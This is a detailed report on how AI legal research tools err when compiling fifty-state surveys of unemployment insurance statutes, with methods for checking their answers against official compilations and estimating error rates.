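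It does not contain a 120-day deadline either, and its timetable is hard to reconcile with one. Tennessee's rate year begins on July 1, and the state calculates rates from employers' records as of the preceding December 31. Premiums on the previous year's wages still count if the employer pays them by January 31. A payment made 120 days into the rate year would arrive in late October, about nine months after that cutoff.

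Westlaw AI may have adapted its claim about refunds from a clause in the section, although Afane and colleagues found no basis for the claim there. The clause states that nothing in the section authorizes a refund of money lawfully paid into the unemployment fund. Another clause rules out cash refunds for certain employers whose business closed because an owner or officer joined the armed forces. Neither clause is about voluntary contributions.

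The deadline in Westlaw AI's answer matches federal law in both its length and its starting point. Under the *Internal Revenue Code*, employers can receive an additional federal tax credit for a reduced state rate only if the state meets certain conditions, which generally tie reductions to the employer's experience with unemployment. Section 3303(d) also allows a state to count voluntary contributions if employers make them within 120 days after the start of the year in which the reduced rate applies.

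But § 3303(d) only permits a state to offer this option and limits how late the payment can be. It does not give employers a right to make these payments. The Senate Finance Committee's *Clarifying the Federal Unemployment Tax Act* (1947) described the proposal as approving employers' existing practice of making voluntary contributions "under the provisions of the State law" and setting a definite period for them. The federal deadline does not create such a provision in a state that lacks one.

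Other sources also suggest that Tennessee has no such provision. *Premiums* (2019), the part of the Tennessee Code that contains section 50-7-403, has no heading that mentions voluntary contributions. The Tennessee Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *How is my premium rate determined* names only two factors for experience-rated employers, the reserve ratio and the level of the state fund. The department's *Employer Tax Rate Changes 1/31 Notice Explanation* cites section 50-7-403 as explaining all the premium requirements. Brightmine, an information service for human resources departments, states directly that Tennessee does not permit voluntary contributions to lower an employer's rate.

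The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2021) warns that it is not an official interpretation of state law, so Tennessee's absence from it would not be conclusive on its own. Tennessee may also have amended its law after 2019. But all the available evidence supports the same answer.

It is unclear how the federal deadline got into the answer. For Virginia, Westlaw AI wrote that "the provided statutes do not explicitly mention this 120-day deadline", but still answered yes based on "general practice". The word "this" suggests the deadline was in the question or in other text supplied to the model. The model may also have learned it in training, from federal law or from other states' statutes.

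### Four kinds of reading error

The errors on the four questions fall into four overlapping groups.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | The tool extends a rule to a similar subject | Because Alaska deducts child support, it can deduct food-stamp debts |
| Confusion of concepts | The tool treats two different rules as the same | Iowa's test for who qualifies is its formula for benefits |
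| Speculation | The tool infers a specific rule from a general framework | Because Alaska allows reduced tax rates, employers can make voluntary contributions |
| Invented detail | The tool adds terms that the cited provision does not contain | Tennessee employers have 120 days to pay |

Afane and colleagues describe many of these patterns but do not count the errors of each kind. Some answers contain more than one kind. For Utah, Westlaw AI confused the transfer of a business's record with a voluntary payment, then speculated that one "indicates" the other.

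Clear definitions in the question should help most when a tool confuses two concepts, but even with the full background, Lexis+ AI reported Texas's rule for injured workers as an alternative base period. Definitions are less likely to prevent speculation, since a model can correctly define a voluntary contribution and still infer a provision for one from a general tax schedule.

Experts can also cite a related provision in place of the right one. Afane and colleagues, for example, discuss whether Utah forgives overpaid unemployment benefits when the agency made the mistake. They cite a section under which the state gives up its claim to attorney fees in such cases but can still recover the overpayment, and they sensibly conclude that this does not waive the debt. But the text they quote refers to public assistance fraud and the recovery of medical benefits, so the section appears to govern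 public assistance, not unemployment insurance, which may have a different rule.

Readers can catch many of the tools' errors from the wording of the answer. The words "indicates", "suggests" and "supports" often appear where a tool claims more than the provision covers. Other answers include wording that reveals the error, such as "extended base period" for Kentucky, "eligibility" for Iowa, and the admission about the missing deadline for Virginia. Invented details come with no such signs. The Tennessee answer reads like an accurate summary, and readers can find the error only by checking the statute.

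### Why long answers are harder to check

Westlaw AI's answer for Alaska on food-stamp debts has just over 200 words and four citations. STARA's answer for Alabama has about 40 words and one citation, and it quotes the operative clause. A reader can compare that quotation with the statute in a minute or two.

The usual check for a bad citation would not expose the Alaska error. A lawyer who opened AS 23.20.401 would find that the section exists, concerns unemployment benefits and allows deductions for child support, as Westlaw AI reported. After confirming one or two citations, the lawyer might reasonably trust the rest. But in each paragraph the summary of the law is accurate, and the mistake is in the sentence that applies it to food-stamp debts.

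Several citations can also make a weak answer look well supported. Extra citations strengthen an answer only if the provisions cited authorize the deduction. Nor does the number of citations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Alabama, Westlaw AI correctly answered yes but added other provisions that had no bearing on the result.

A false positive takes longer to check than a correct report that a provision exists. The reader can confirm a correct answer at the first cited provision that contains the operative clause, but has to examine every citation to reject a wrong one. Even then, the rule might appear in a provision the tool did not cite, so ruling it out requires a further search of the code.

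Checking citations can take hours in a fifty-state survey. If all 20 of Westlaw AI's wrong answers on food-stamp debts had four citations, as the Alaska answer did, and a lawyer needed five minutes per citation, checking them would take 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for a single question. That is between a third and two thirds of Thomson Reuters' estimate for compiling a whole survey by hand.

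A reader can save time by first identifying what the law would have to say for a "yes" to be correct. For Alaska, a provision would have to mention both food-stamp debts and deductions from unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI's own descriptions show that none of the four cited provisions does, so the reader can set the answer aside and search the code for one that does.

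## How a standard federal definition is reported as a state difference

Determining whether a state's law differs from federal law requires comparing the two texts, because a state code rarely contains a clause saying that it departs from a federal rule.

These questions are prone to false positives because every state has to define which employers owe unemployment tax, so a search can find a relevant section in all fifty. By contrast, a state without a rule on voluntary contributions may have no section about them. Finding a state's definition does not show whether it matches the federal one. A tool that treats any relevant section as a yes would report fifty differences, and Westlaw AI reported 41.

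To answer correctly, a tool has to find the state definition now in force and the federal definition, match their parts, and check each pair for a difference that matters. It may lack one of the two texts. Hariri and Ho's RAG systems searched only state statutes and regulations, so the model had to take the federal rule from the background text in the question or from its training.

### The federal test beside two state definitions

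The federal definition is in section 3306(a) of the Internal Revenue Code. Under its general test, a business is an employer for a calendar year if it met either of these conditions in that year or the year before:

- it paid wages of $1,500 or more in any calendar quarter
- it employed at least one person for some part of the day on 20 days, each in a different calendar week

Colorado copied this test in Section 8-70-113 of the Colorado Revised Statutes. Alaska's test is much broader. It defines an employer as an employing unit that has one or more people in employment "for some portion of a day within the calendar year". The Alaska Department of Labor's *Appeals Guide* quotes this definition, and FindLaw's copy of the state code has the same wording.

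| Element | Federal law | Colorado | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be an employer | Any person | Any employing unit | Any employing unit |
| Minimum wages | $1,500 in a quarter | $1,500 in a quarter | None |
| Minimum number of workers | One | One | One |
| Minimum time | Part of a day in each of 20 different weeks | Part of a day in each of 20 different weeks | Part of one day |
| What the employer must meet | The wage or the time condition | The wage or the time condition | The time condition |
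| Years that count | Current or preceding | Current or preceding | Current |

The first row shows only a difference in vocabulary. The states use "employing unit" for any entity that has people working for it, and "person" in the federal statute includes companies.

Colorado's text has other superficial differences from the federal text. It puts the words about part of a day in a different place and spells out its numbers, so a keyword search for "$1,500" would match the federal text but miss Colorado's "one thousand five hundred dollars". It also treats a week that contains both December 31 and January 1 as two weeks. This seems to change nothing, though it looks like a local rule, because all 20 days have to fall in the same calendar year.

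One way to tell whether a difference between two tests matters is to look for an employer that passes one and fails the other. The table below applies the tests to three shops, each with one employee and none the year before. It also includes California, where the threshold is wages of more than $100 in any quarter, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

| The shop's only employee | Federal law | Colorado | Alaska | California |
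|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works one day for $90 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Works every weekday for four weeks in one quarter, at $70 a day | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Works one morning a week for 20 weeks from January, at $50 a morning | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The second employee earns $1,400 and works on 20 days, but in only four different weeks, so the shop meets neither federal condition. The third earns $1,000 but works in 20 different weeks, which is enough. Alaska and California each cover at least one shop that federal law does not. The federal and Colorado columns match, and they would match for any shop under the general test, because the conditions are the same.

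### Twenty days or twenty weeks

In an example from Hariri and Ho, Google's Gemini still reported a difference, giving Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks.

Each figure is half of the same rule, which requires 20 days, each in a different week. The model shortened the rule in two ways and reported the results as two different rules. If Colorado really required only 20 days, the second shop in the table would owe state unemployment tax after four weeks while still owing no federal tax.

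The "20 weeks" that Hariri and Ho describe as an error is the usual shorthand for the federal rule. The U.S. Department of Labor uses "FUTA 20 weeks/$1,500 rule" in the title of a table. The phrase also appears in a sample answer about Alaska that Hariri and Ho print, so Gemini probably took it from the question's background text. If so, Gemini compared a summary of the federal rule with the full wording of the state rule. If it had been given the text of section 3306(a), it would have had "20 days" and "a different calendar week" on both sides of the comparison.

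A model can make this error without a strong tendency to answer yes, and Gemini showed no such tendency in these experiments. Hariri and Ho write that such mistakes are not isolated, but their evidence is the models' overall accuracy rather than a count of failed comparisons.

### Expired state rules and older federal ones

Colorado's section also contains an obsolete definition, which comes before the current one. From 1986 through 1998, an employer was any employing unit that had at least one worker "at any time", which is essentially Alaska's rule today. The copy of the federal test is in the statute's next paragraph and applies from 1999. Like Vermont's lapsed rule on extended benefits, the old definition could mislead a tool that stops at the first match.

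Other states have also changed their tests. *Coverage*, a chapter of the 2003 *Comparison*, lists 21 states with a definition of their own. The U.S. Department of Labor's 2021 edition also lists 21, but it omits Connecticut and North Carolina and adds Indiana and Iowa. A survey based on the 2003 list would now be wrong about four states, although its total would be right.

The federal test has changed too. It originally covered only employers with eight or more workers, but Congress lowered the number to four in 1956 and to one in 1972. A state provision that mentions four workers could be left over from the 1956 federal rule. It could also concern nonprofits, since states still have to cover only those with at least four workers in 20 weeks of the year. The provision would not be evidence of a separate general state test in either case.

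### How many of the 41 answers were wrong

Afane and colleagues report that Westlaw AI classified 41 states as defining "employer" differently from federal law. They add that these states actually "parrot" the federal thresholds for wages and weeks, but fewer than 41 states have copied those thresholds.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions* for January 2026 gives each state's test. Twenty-one of the fifty state tests differ from the federal test.

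| State test | States |
|---|---|
| Any employment or any wages | Alaska, Hawaii, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Utah, Washington, Wyoming |
| Wages only, with a lower threshold | California, Montana, Nevada, New Jersey, New York |
| One employee for 10 or more days in a year | Arkansas |
| Weeks or wages, with at least one lower threshold | Massachusetts, Michigan, New Mexico, Oregon |

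The other 29 states use the federal test. Even if Westlaw AI's list of 41 included every state that really differs, the rest of the list would be wrong:

- fewest possible false positives = 41 − 21 = 20

The tool produced at most 29 false positives, which would mean that it reported a difference for every state that copied the federal test. Its precision on this question was therefore between 29 percent (12 of 41) and 51 percent (21 of 41). A likely number of false positives is 22, assuming that the tool identified real differences as often as it found listed provisions in the whole test (a recall of 0.91) and so named 19 of the 21.

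Westlaw AI wrongly reported a difference for at least 20 of the 29 states with the federal test, or 69 percent. That is above its average of about 15 per question type.

The minimum falls to 17 if the researchers counted the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands among the 41 "states", because all three also have tests of their own. Using the 2026 table instead of the 2023 answer key probably makes no difference, because the same 21 states appear in the department's 2021 edition. The department could have misclassified a state, but its entries for Colorado and Alaska agree with the statutes, and Afane and colleagues do not include employer definitions among the gaps they list.

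The study's scoring is probably right, because the answer key already counts yes as correct for states such as Alaska and California. Afane and colleagues seem to have described all of Westlaw AI's yes answers as errors when only about half were. They give no examples of the 41 answers, so it is unknown whether the tool misread the thresholds, relied on expired text or pointed to a rule for some special group of employers.

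The four states in the last row of the table show why the comparison has to cover every element. Massachusetts keeps the federal wage threshold of $1,500 but requires only 13 weeks. Michigan and New Mexico keep the 20 weeks but have lower wage thresholds. A tool that checked only the matching element would answer no and miss the difference.

STARA missed differences on a similar question, whether a state covers more nonprofit organizations than federal law requires. This question and one about part-time work searches accounted for 24 of its 69 false negatives in the whole test. Afane and colleagues blame the keyword filters, which sometimes removed statutes with unusual wording before they reached the language model.

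### What should count as a difference

Afane and colleagues point out that it is ambiguous whether special rules for farms, households or nonprofit organizations count as a difference. If they do, some of Westlaw AI's yes answers may be defensible. The Internal Revenue Code itself has separate tests for farms and households. A farm is an employer if it pays $20,000 in wages in a quarter or has 10 workers in 20 weeks, and a household is an employer if it pays domestic workers $1,000 in cash in a quarter.

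The U.S. Department of Labor's 2021 *Comparison* shows three states that follow the general federal test but depart from one of the special tests for farms and households. Florida covers farms with five workers in 20 weeks or a quarterly payroll of $10,000, and Texas covers those with three workers or $6,250. Virginia excludes some care provided in private homes. An answer that any of these states differs from federal law is correct only if the question covers farms and households as well as ordinary businesses.

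The number of errors therefore depends on the definition of "different".

| What counts as a difference | States that differ | Fewest wrong answers among the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The general thresholds | 21 | 20 |
| The general, farm or household rules | 24 | 17 |
| Any difference in which employers the law covers | 50 | 0 |

Farm and household rules could make at most three of the answers correct. For all 41 to be correct, 17 of the remaining 26 states would have to differ in some other way, such as in their treatment of nonprofit organizations.

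The last row follows from federal law, which exempts charities, state and local governments and Indian tribes from the federal unemployment tax but requires states to cover many of their workers. Colorado's definition of "employer" therefore includes tribes and certain nonprofit organizations. Counting this coverage as a difference from the federal definition would make a survey useless, because the answer would be the same for all fifty states. On that reading, Westlaw AI's only mistake was to leave out nine states.

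LaborBench avoids this reading by having separate questions on farm work and nonprofit organizations. Afane and colleagues label the employer question "employer definition threshold" in their list of STARA's search filters, which also suggests that only the general test was meant. The shortened version of the question they gave Westlaw AI may have been less clear, but they do not print it.

State and federal law can treat the same business differently even when their thresholds match, because the definition of "employer" depends on other definitions. Colorado's code has separate sections that exclude certain taxi drivers and youth sports coaches from "employment". States also use different tests to separate employees from independent contractors. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, Connecticut treats workers as employees unless they are free from the company's control, work outside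 its usual business or premises, and have an independent business of their own. Colorado uses only the first and third of these conditions, and the federal tax authorities weigh a wider range of facts. A shop whose only worker is an employee under the state test but a contractor under the federal one could owe state tax but not federal tax.

The differences mostly affect very small employers, such as someone who hires one person for a few weeks. Colorado's definition has a catch-all clause for any employing unit that owes federal unemployment tax and can claim a credit for its state payments, and most states have a similar rule. A company that meets the federal test will therefore usually owe state tax too, whatever the state's own thresholds.

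A question about employer thresholds can state the federal rule and define "different" within Westlaw AI's former 300-character limit: "Ignoring farm, household and nonprofit employers, does the state now set any threshold for becoming an employer other than $1,500 in wages in a quarter, or one worker on at least one day in each of 20 different weeks?" A correct yes would include a current state threshold that is not in the question, such as California's $100 or Massachusetts's 13 weeks, but Colorado has none.

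## How to check answers against official compilations

Comparing a tool's fifty-state survey with an official compilation takes minutes and shows a lawyer where to start reading, but it does not establish which is correct when they disagree. The Department of Labor's *Comparison*, the answer key for the 2026 test, omits more than a hundred provisions that state codes contain, so the lawyer has to resolve each disagreement by reading the statute itself.

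### The procedure

1. Choose a compilation by people who know the field, such as the agency that supervises the programs. One that cites the statutes behind its entries saves a great deal of time, but the *Comparison* does not.
2. Match it to the survey. Both should ask the same question about the same date and draw on the same kinds of law. If the compilation includes regulations and the survey covers only statutes, some disagreements will mean nothing.
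3. List the disagreements in both directions: the apparent false positives, and the apparent false negatives, where the tool answers no and the compilation yes.
4. Read the statute that the tool cited and look for an operative clause. For an apparent false negative there is usually no citation to open, so the reader has to search the relevant chapter of the code.
5. Label each case. It is a tool error if the law has no operative clause, or if the tool answered no and the law has one. It is a compilation gap if the clause exists, was in force on the survey's date and is missing from the compilation. It is an unclear question if the answer depends on a definition that nobody supplied.

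If the question is unclear, the reader has to write a new definition and apply it to every state, including those where the tool and the compilation agreed. Otherwise the survey will use one standard for the disputed states and another for the rest.

### Self-employment assistance as a worked example

Self-employment assistance pays unemployed people a weekly allowance, equal to their regular benefit, while they work full-time on starting a business. They do not have to look for a job in the meantime. States may choose whether to offer it.

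The result of a check depends on which compilation is used. The Congressional Research Service's *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program* (2023) reproduces the list from the 2022 *Comparison*. In that list, eight states had active programs (Delaware, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island), while Louisiana and Maine had a law but no active program. The same ten states make up the answer key in the 2026 test. The U.S. Department of Labor's undated fact sheet, *Self-Employment Assistance*, lists only five states with active programs. A lawyer who checked a tool against the fact sheet would wrongly doubt correct answers for Louisiana, Maine, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island.

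Louisiana and Maine count because the question is whether state law provides for such a program. A state can start or stop a program without changing its statute. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report, which used the 2013 *Comparison*, listed Mississippi as having a law but no program. Mississippi had participants the next year and reactivated its program in July 2022. A survey that counted only running programs would have had to change Mississippi's entry each time, although the state's authority to run one may never have changed.

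STARA, the Stanford research tool, found nine of the ten listed states and named five others: California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington. Afane and colleagues confirmed that the *Comparison* had missed all five. Westlaw AI named 14 states that were not on the list, and the researchers confirmed only three. The other 11 were Arizona, Illinois, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Utah and Wisconsin.

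The five confirmed states are a good test of the procedure, because a second look supports some of them better than others.

| State | What the law provides | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | A section that lets eligible people receive the allowance | Compilation gap |
| Washington | A section that requires the state to tell eligible people about the program | Compilation gap |
| Maryland | A provision that the researchers found in the code | Compilation gap |
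| Minnesota | A differently named program that allows benefits during business training | Unclear question |
| California | A statement of purpose left over from a repealed program | Probably a tool error |

The clearest statute is the Vermont General Assembly's *Self-Employment Assistance Program*, section 1340a of the state's labor title. An individual who meets five conditions "may receive a self-employment assistance allowance." The section sets the weekly amount, waives the job search requirement and limits the program to 35 people at a time. It took effect in February 2020, so the 2022 and 2023 editions of the *Comparison* should have included it.

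California's code still states the purpose of a self-employment assistance program but no longer contains the sections that set the allowance and the conditions for receiving it. Public.Law's *Unemployment Insurance Code section 1300*, a copy of the state code on a free legal website, describes the needs of laid-off workers and states that it is "the purpose of this article to authorize the payment" of benefits to those who want to become self-employed. That statement alone does not entitle anyone to benefits. Public.Law's *Unemployment Compensation Benefits*, the chapter's table of contents, lists section 1300 as the only section in the article on self-employment assistance.

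The legislative history explains why. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 152* (2013), the state enacted the program in 1994 and repealed it in 2005. The bill would have created a similar program in a new article, but the current chapter contains no such article. The Congressional Research Service also counts California among the states that once had a law but never had an active program. If STARA relied on section 1300, it returned a provision on the same topic rather than an operative clause, and the researchers who checked its answer missed the error.

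Whether Minnesota counts as having a self-employment assistance program depends on the definition. Its CLIMB program lets people keep their unemployment benefits during entrepreneurial training, and Afane and colleagues count it because it serves the same function. A survey of programs that meet the federal definition might have to leave it out. Either definition works if the reader applies it to all fifty states.

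Maryland shows why an old edition can help. The 2013 *Comparison* listed the state as having a law but no program, and the 2022 edition did not list it at all. The omission could have meant a repeal or an oversight, but the researchers found the provision in the code, which suggests an oversight.

The study's account of which programs are running also needs checking. Afane and colleagues describe Vermont's program as active and Washington's as inactive, but recent evidence suggests the opposite. In April 2026, Vermont Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Self-Employment Assistance Program* (2026) proposed the rule needed to implement section 1340a and warned that without one the "statutory mandate" would remain "unexecuted". In records through 2022, Vermont's last participants were three people in 2013 and one in 2014. Washington Employment Security Department's *Self-Employment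 Assistance program (SEAP)* gives the score applicants need to qualify in 2026. Neither mistake affects the yes-or-no answer about the statute, but both would matter to someone who wanted to enroll.

### Gaps in the Comparison

There were other cases like self-employment assistance. Afane and colleagues read the law behind all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives and judged that 135 were real provisions missing from the *Comparison*. Another 44 were reasoning errors, and in the remaining two STARA had cited the wrong state's law.

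Reclassifying 135 answers out of 1,647 adds 8.2 percentage points to STARA's accuracy, which rises from 0.83 to 0.92 after rounding. The effect on precision is larger. A precision of 0.76 with 181 wrong yes answers implies about 573 right ones. After the correction:

- corrected precision = (573 + 135) / (573 + 181) = 708 / 754 = 0.94

The gaps vary by topic and state. The most common concern when a state waives repayment of benefits it should not have paid. Another 16 concern the treatment of retirement payments, 12 concern rules on alcohol or drugs, and 10 concern special taxes to repay loans and interest. The researchers found nine gaps in only 31 questions for Michigan, but none for Arizona or Kentucky. A "no" in the *Comparison* is therefore weaker evidence against a tool's "yes" for Michigan than for Kentucky.

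Afane and colleagues suggest that the omissions occur because states use different words for the same concept and sometimes put the relevant language in a definition or a cross-reference, where lawyers filling in a table can easily overlook it. Much the same features make statutes hard for search software to handle.

The *Comparison*, for example, lists financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving repayment of overpaid benefits, but the statute has others. Public.Law's *CA Unemp Ins Code Section 1375* makes a person liable for any overpayment "unless any of the following is applicable". One exception covers people who were not at fault and did not commit fraud, if recovery would be "against equity and good conscience". Another lets the department waive the debt if the overpayment resulted directly from inducement, solicitation or coercion by the employer.

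The omission of the equity ground cannot be due to a recent amendment, because Justice Tobriner of the California Supreme Court quoted the phrase "equity and good conscience" from section 1375 in a 1970s opinion. The section does not mention financial hardship, but the Department of Labor may have taken the phrase to mean hardship in practice. If so, that part of the disagreement is about classification. This would not explain why the employer ground is missing.

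STARA's corrected score is probably somewhat too high. The researchers reread the law where STARA had answered yes and the *Comparison* no, but they did not systematically recheck cases where both had answered no, so any provision that both missed still counts as a correct answer. California's repealed program also suggests that a second review would not uphold all 135 confirmations. Removing a few would barely change the score, since each accounts for only 0.06 of a percentage point.

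### Rules that apply only in part

Some provisions grant only part of what a question covers. The reader needs a written rule for labelling these cases, because two careful people could otherwise read the same statute and record opposite answers.

Section 35A-3-603 of the Utah code, which Afane and colleagues cite on overpayments caused by the agency's own error, illustrates the problem. A person has to return an overpayment regardless of fault, but if the department made the mistake and sues to recover the money, it cannot also collect its attorney fees and costs. The person being sued gets some relief but still owes the debt, so Afane and colleagues answer no. (Because the section appears to govern public assistance, a reader would also have to find the equivalent rule for unemployment insurance before labelling Utah.)

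They answer yes, however, for Colorado's rule on part-time work searches, which helps only claimants with a documented medical impairment. One convention makes the two decisions consistent:

- Answer yes if the law gives at least some claimants the whole of what the question asks about. Otherwise, answer no and note any partial relief.

The answer for Colorado is yes because it fully accepts a part-time search from some people, while the answer for Utah is no because it does not forgive the debt for anyone. A survey for claimants' lawyers might need "partial" as a third label, since someone facing a suit over an overpayment would want to know about Utah's exception.

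The convention should also cover conclusions that a reader has to infer. For example, one question was whether a state ignores retirement payments that have no connection with the claimant's work during the base period. Colorado's statute has no clause exempting such payments, but it reduces benefits only for pensions to which a base-period employer contributed, so the researchers reasonably inferred that other pensions do not count.

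Recording the exact text behind each label makes mistakes easier to find. The passage that Afane and colleagues present as Colorado's rule on part-time work ends with references to a 1949 revision and a 1965 public act. Connecticut's code uses that form, so the passage probably comes from Connecticut.

### Estimating Westlaw AI's true error count

Nobody has read the law behind all 596 of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives, but the researchers did check five questions by hand. They upheld 3 of 14 answers on self-employment assistance, 1 of 21 on food-stamp debts, 1 of 12 on alternative base periods, 6 of 21 on benefit formulas and 0 of 16 on voluntary contributions. Together:

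- share upheld = (3 + 1 + 1 + 6 + 0) / (14 + 21 + 12 + 21 + 16) = 11 / 84 = 13 percent

If the same share held for the rest, about 78 of the 596 answers would be right and 518 wrong. Westlaw AI's precision would rise from 0.50 to about 0.57, and its accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.63.

These figures are rough. The share of answers upheld ranged from zero to 29 percent, depending on the question. Because a tool tends to repeat its mistakes across states, the 84 answers carry little more information than five independent observations would, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to slightly more than a quarter. A few of the 11 decisions are also debatable, and one of the three upheld answers on self-employment assistance may have been California's.

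The researchers did not choose the five questions at random either. None is about overpayment waivers, where the *Comparison* has the most gaps, so the estimate may understate how often Westlaw AI was right.

The 135 gaps that STARA exposed offer a way to test this. If Westlaw AI answered yes for these provisions 91 percent of the time, as it did for those in the *Comparison*, about 123 of its apparent false positives, or 21 percent, would be correct. Together, the two methods suggest that between an eighth and a fifth of the disputed answers were right, which leaves roughly 470 to 520 real false positives.

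### What the check misses

A comparison of two lists cannot reveal a provision that is missing from both. The number of such provisions can be estimated if the two lists overlook things independently of each other. The *Comparison* missed 135 provisions that STARA found, STARA missed 69 that the *Comparison* lists, and about 573 are in both:

- estimated number missing from both = 135 × 69 / 573 ≈ 16

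The real number is probably higher, because both lawyers and keyword filters can get unusual wording wrong. Some of STARA's 69 misses also involve rules that exist only in regulations, which STARA did not search, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

A reader who finds no operative clause in the statute should check the regulations before calling the compilation's entry a mistake. The source documents for the *Comparison* mark such rules "R", or "I" if they rest on an agency's interpretation.

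The law may also have changed since the compilation was published. The U.S. Department of Labor publishes a report that summarizes recent amendments to state statutes and regulations, which can help readers find changes made between editions.

An old entry can mislead readers about whether a program still exists. The 2013 *Comparison* listed New York's self-employment program as expiring in December 2015, and the 2022 edition gave December 2023. But Black Enterprise's *Unemployment Benefits Could Help You Boss Up* (2026) reported in August that New York was among five states whose agencies had confirmed that their programs were active.

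Compilations sometimes include warnings about these limits. *Extensions and Special Programs*, a chapter of the 2007 *Comparison*, urges caution with its table of states that pay additional weeks of benefits. Some of the listed programs depended on annual funding and might not have been in effect, and the table left out short-term programs whose authorization had expired.

Finally, a tool can correctly answer yes but cite the wrong law. Lexis+ AI, for example, gave the correct answer on food-stamp debts in New Hampshire but cited an irrelevant section. A lawyer who checked only the answers that disagreed with the compilation would miss this error.

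### Sampling yes and no answers

If a survey has too many answers to check individually, a random sample can show whether the survey is reliable enough to use. The reader should sample the yes and no answers separately, because their error rates can differ greatly. The sample should include answers that agree with the compilation and cover every question, since errors tend to cluster by question.

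Suppose a company puts ten questions to a tool for all fifty states and gets 350 yes answers and 150 no answers. A lawyer randomly selects 50 of the yes answers and 30 of the no answers, reads the law for each, and finds that 20 of the yes answers and 3 of the no answers are wrong. The estimates for the whole survey are:

- wrong yes answers = 350 × 20/50 = 140
- wrong no answers = 150 × 3/30 = 15
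- accuracy = (500 − 140 − 15) / 500 = 69 percent

The estimated precision is 210/350, or 0.60, and the estimated recall is 210/225, or 0.93. With sampling error alone, the number of wrong yes answers could plausibly be from about 95 to 185. The error rate for no answers is even less certain, because 3 errors in 30 are consistent with a true rate of 2 to 27 percent. But even at the low end of the range for yes answers, more than a quarter of them would be wrong, so the lawyer could already decide to reread them all.

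A small sample without errors does not rule out a substantial error rate. If 18 percent of a tool's answers were wrong, a random sample of 15 would contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05).

To check a negative answer that has no citation, a lawyer can start with the official compilation and the table of contents for the relevant chapter, then search for other names for the rule and look at the agency's website. For example, a search for "self-employment assistance" would miss Minnesota's CLIMB program if the statute used only the program's own name.

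Sampling measures the error rate but corrects only the answers in the sample. If a client is going to act on the entry for Ohio, someone has to read Ohio's law, however accurate the rest of the survey is.

### Compilations in other fields

Few fields have anything as thorough as the *Comparison*. The ready-made surveys that legal research services sell are useful for checking an AI tool, but a survey from the tool's own vendor may not be fully independent, because the tool could be drawing on the same editorial material.

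Official lists can be incomplete even within a single code. According to Surani and colleagues, the US Department of Justice spent two years in the 1980s trying to count federal crimes and produced only a guess of about 3,000. The Congressional Research Service found 3,359 requirements for federal agencies to submit reports to Congress, while the Clerk of the House of Representatives found 2,500, and both acknowledge that nobody is sure of the total.

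Checking answers about local government is no easier. In 2024, a San Francisco civil grand jury concluded that the city had no accurate and complete list of its own commissions.

Surani and colleagues compared STARA's results with existing lists of criminal provisions, reporting requirements and San Francisco commissions. STARA found 514 additional criminal provisions (a 35 percent increase over the list), 5,365 additional reporting requirements (370 percent) and 34 additional commissions (30 percent). Some of the additions will be errors, but the totals suggest that a provision's absence from such a list is often weak evidence that the law does not contain it. A perfectly accurate tool would appear to produce thousands of false positives if checked against the list of reporting requirements.

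A compilation's listings are usually more reliable than its omissions, because someone had to find each provision before listing it. A compilation is therefore better for finding provisions that a tool missed than for proving that a tool invented one.

### What lawyers have to verify

A lawyer remains responsible for work that an AI tool helped to produce. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, treats checking as part of a lawyer's duty of competence. How much independent checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but it draws on model rules that most states have adopted in some form. If a survey tool's yes answers are wrong as often as the 2026 test indicates, a lawyer probably needs to read the statutes behind them before a client acts.

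The duty to check is stricter for court filings. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports a filing. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. More than 800 involved licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involved people representing themselves.

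Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that offers free citation-checking tools, gives a way to catch each kind of mistake. A lookup tool can show that a case does not exist. A citator, which tracks later decisions, can show that a court has overturned a case. The only check Hicks offers for whether a real case supports the point is to read it carefully.

Software can confirm that section 1300 of California's Unemployment Insurance Code exists, is current and concerns self-employment assistance, but a lawyer still has to read the section to notice that it no longer gives anyone a benefit.

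## System designs that test the text before answering yes

Software can do some of this reading before a lawyer sees an answer. STARA, the Stanford research tool, compares each candidate provision with written criteria and discards those that fail. In the 2026 test, it gave far fewer wrong yes answers than Westlaw AI and missed far fewer provisions than Lexis+ AI. Lawyers cannot buy STARA, which is in closed beta according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Vendors could, however, add parts of its method to their own tools.

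### How STARA searches a code

Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) divides the method into preparing the code, classifying its provisions and reporting the results. Surani and colleagues describe the steps in more detail.

1. **Parse the code into a tree.** Software splits the code down to its smallest numbered units and records which larger unit each belongs to. One section of federal immigration law, 8 U.S.C. § 1154, has eight levels. The software then joins or splits units to make passages of about 1,000 words, without losing their place in the tree.
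2. **Attach context.** Each passage receives its headings, the definitions of terms it uses, the lead-in to any list it belongs to, and any proviso that follows. An ordinary search often leaves these words behind.
3. **Turn the question into criteria.** The user describes what counts and can add examples of provisions that do and do not. A language model rewrites this as a step-by-step test. For a survey of San Francisco's commissions, city officials included boards, committees and task forces but excluded the Board of Supervisors and its own committees. A passage also had to establish such a body, not merely mention one.
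4. **Filter by keyword.** Broad search patterns reduce the code to several thousand candidates.
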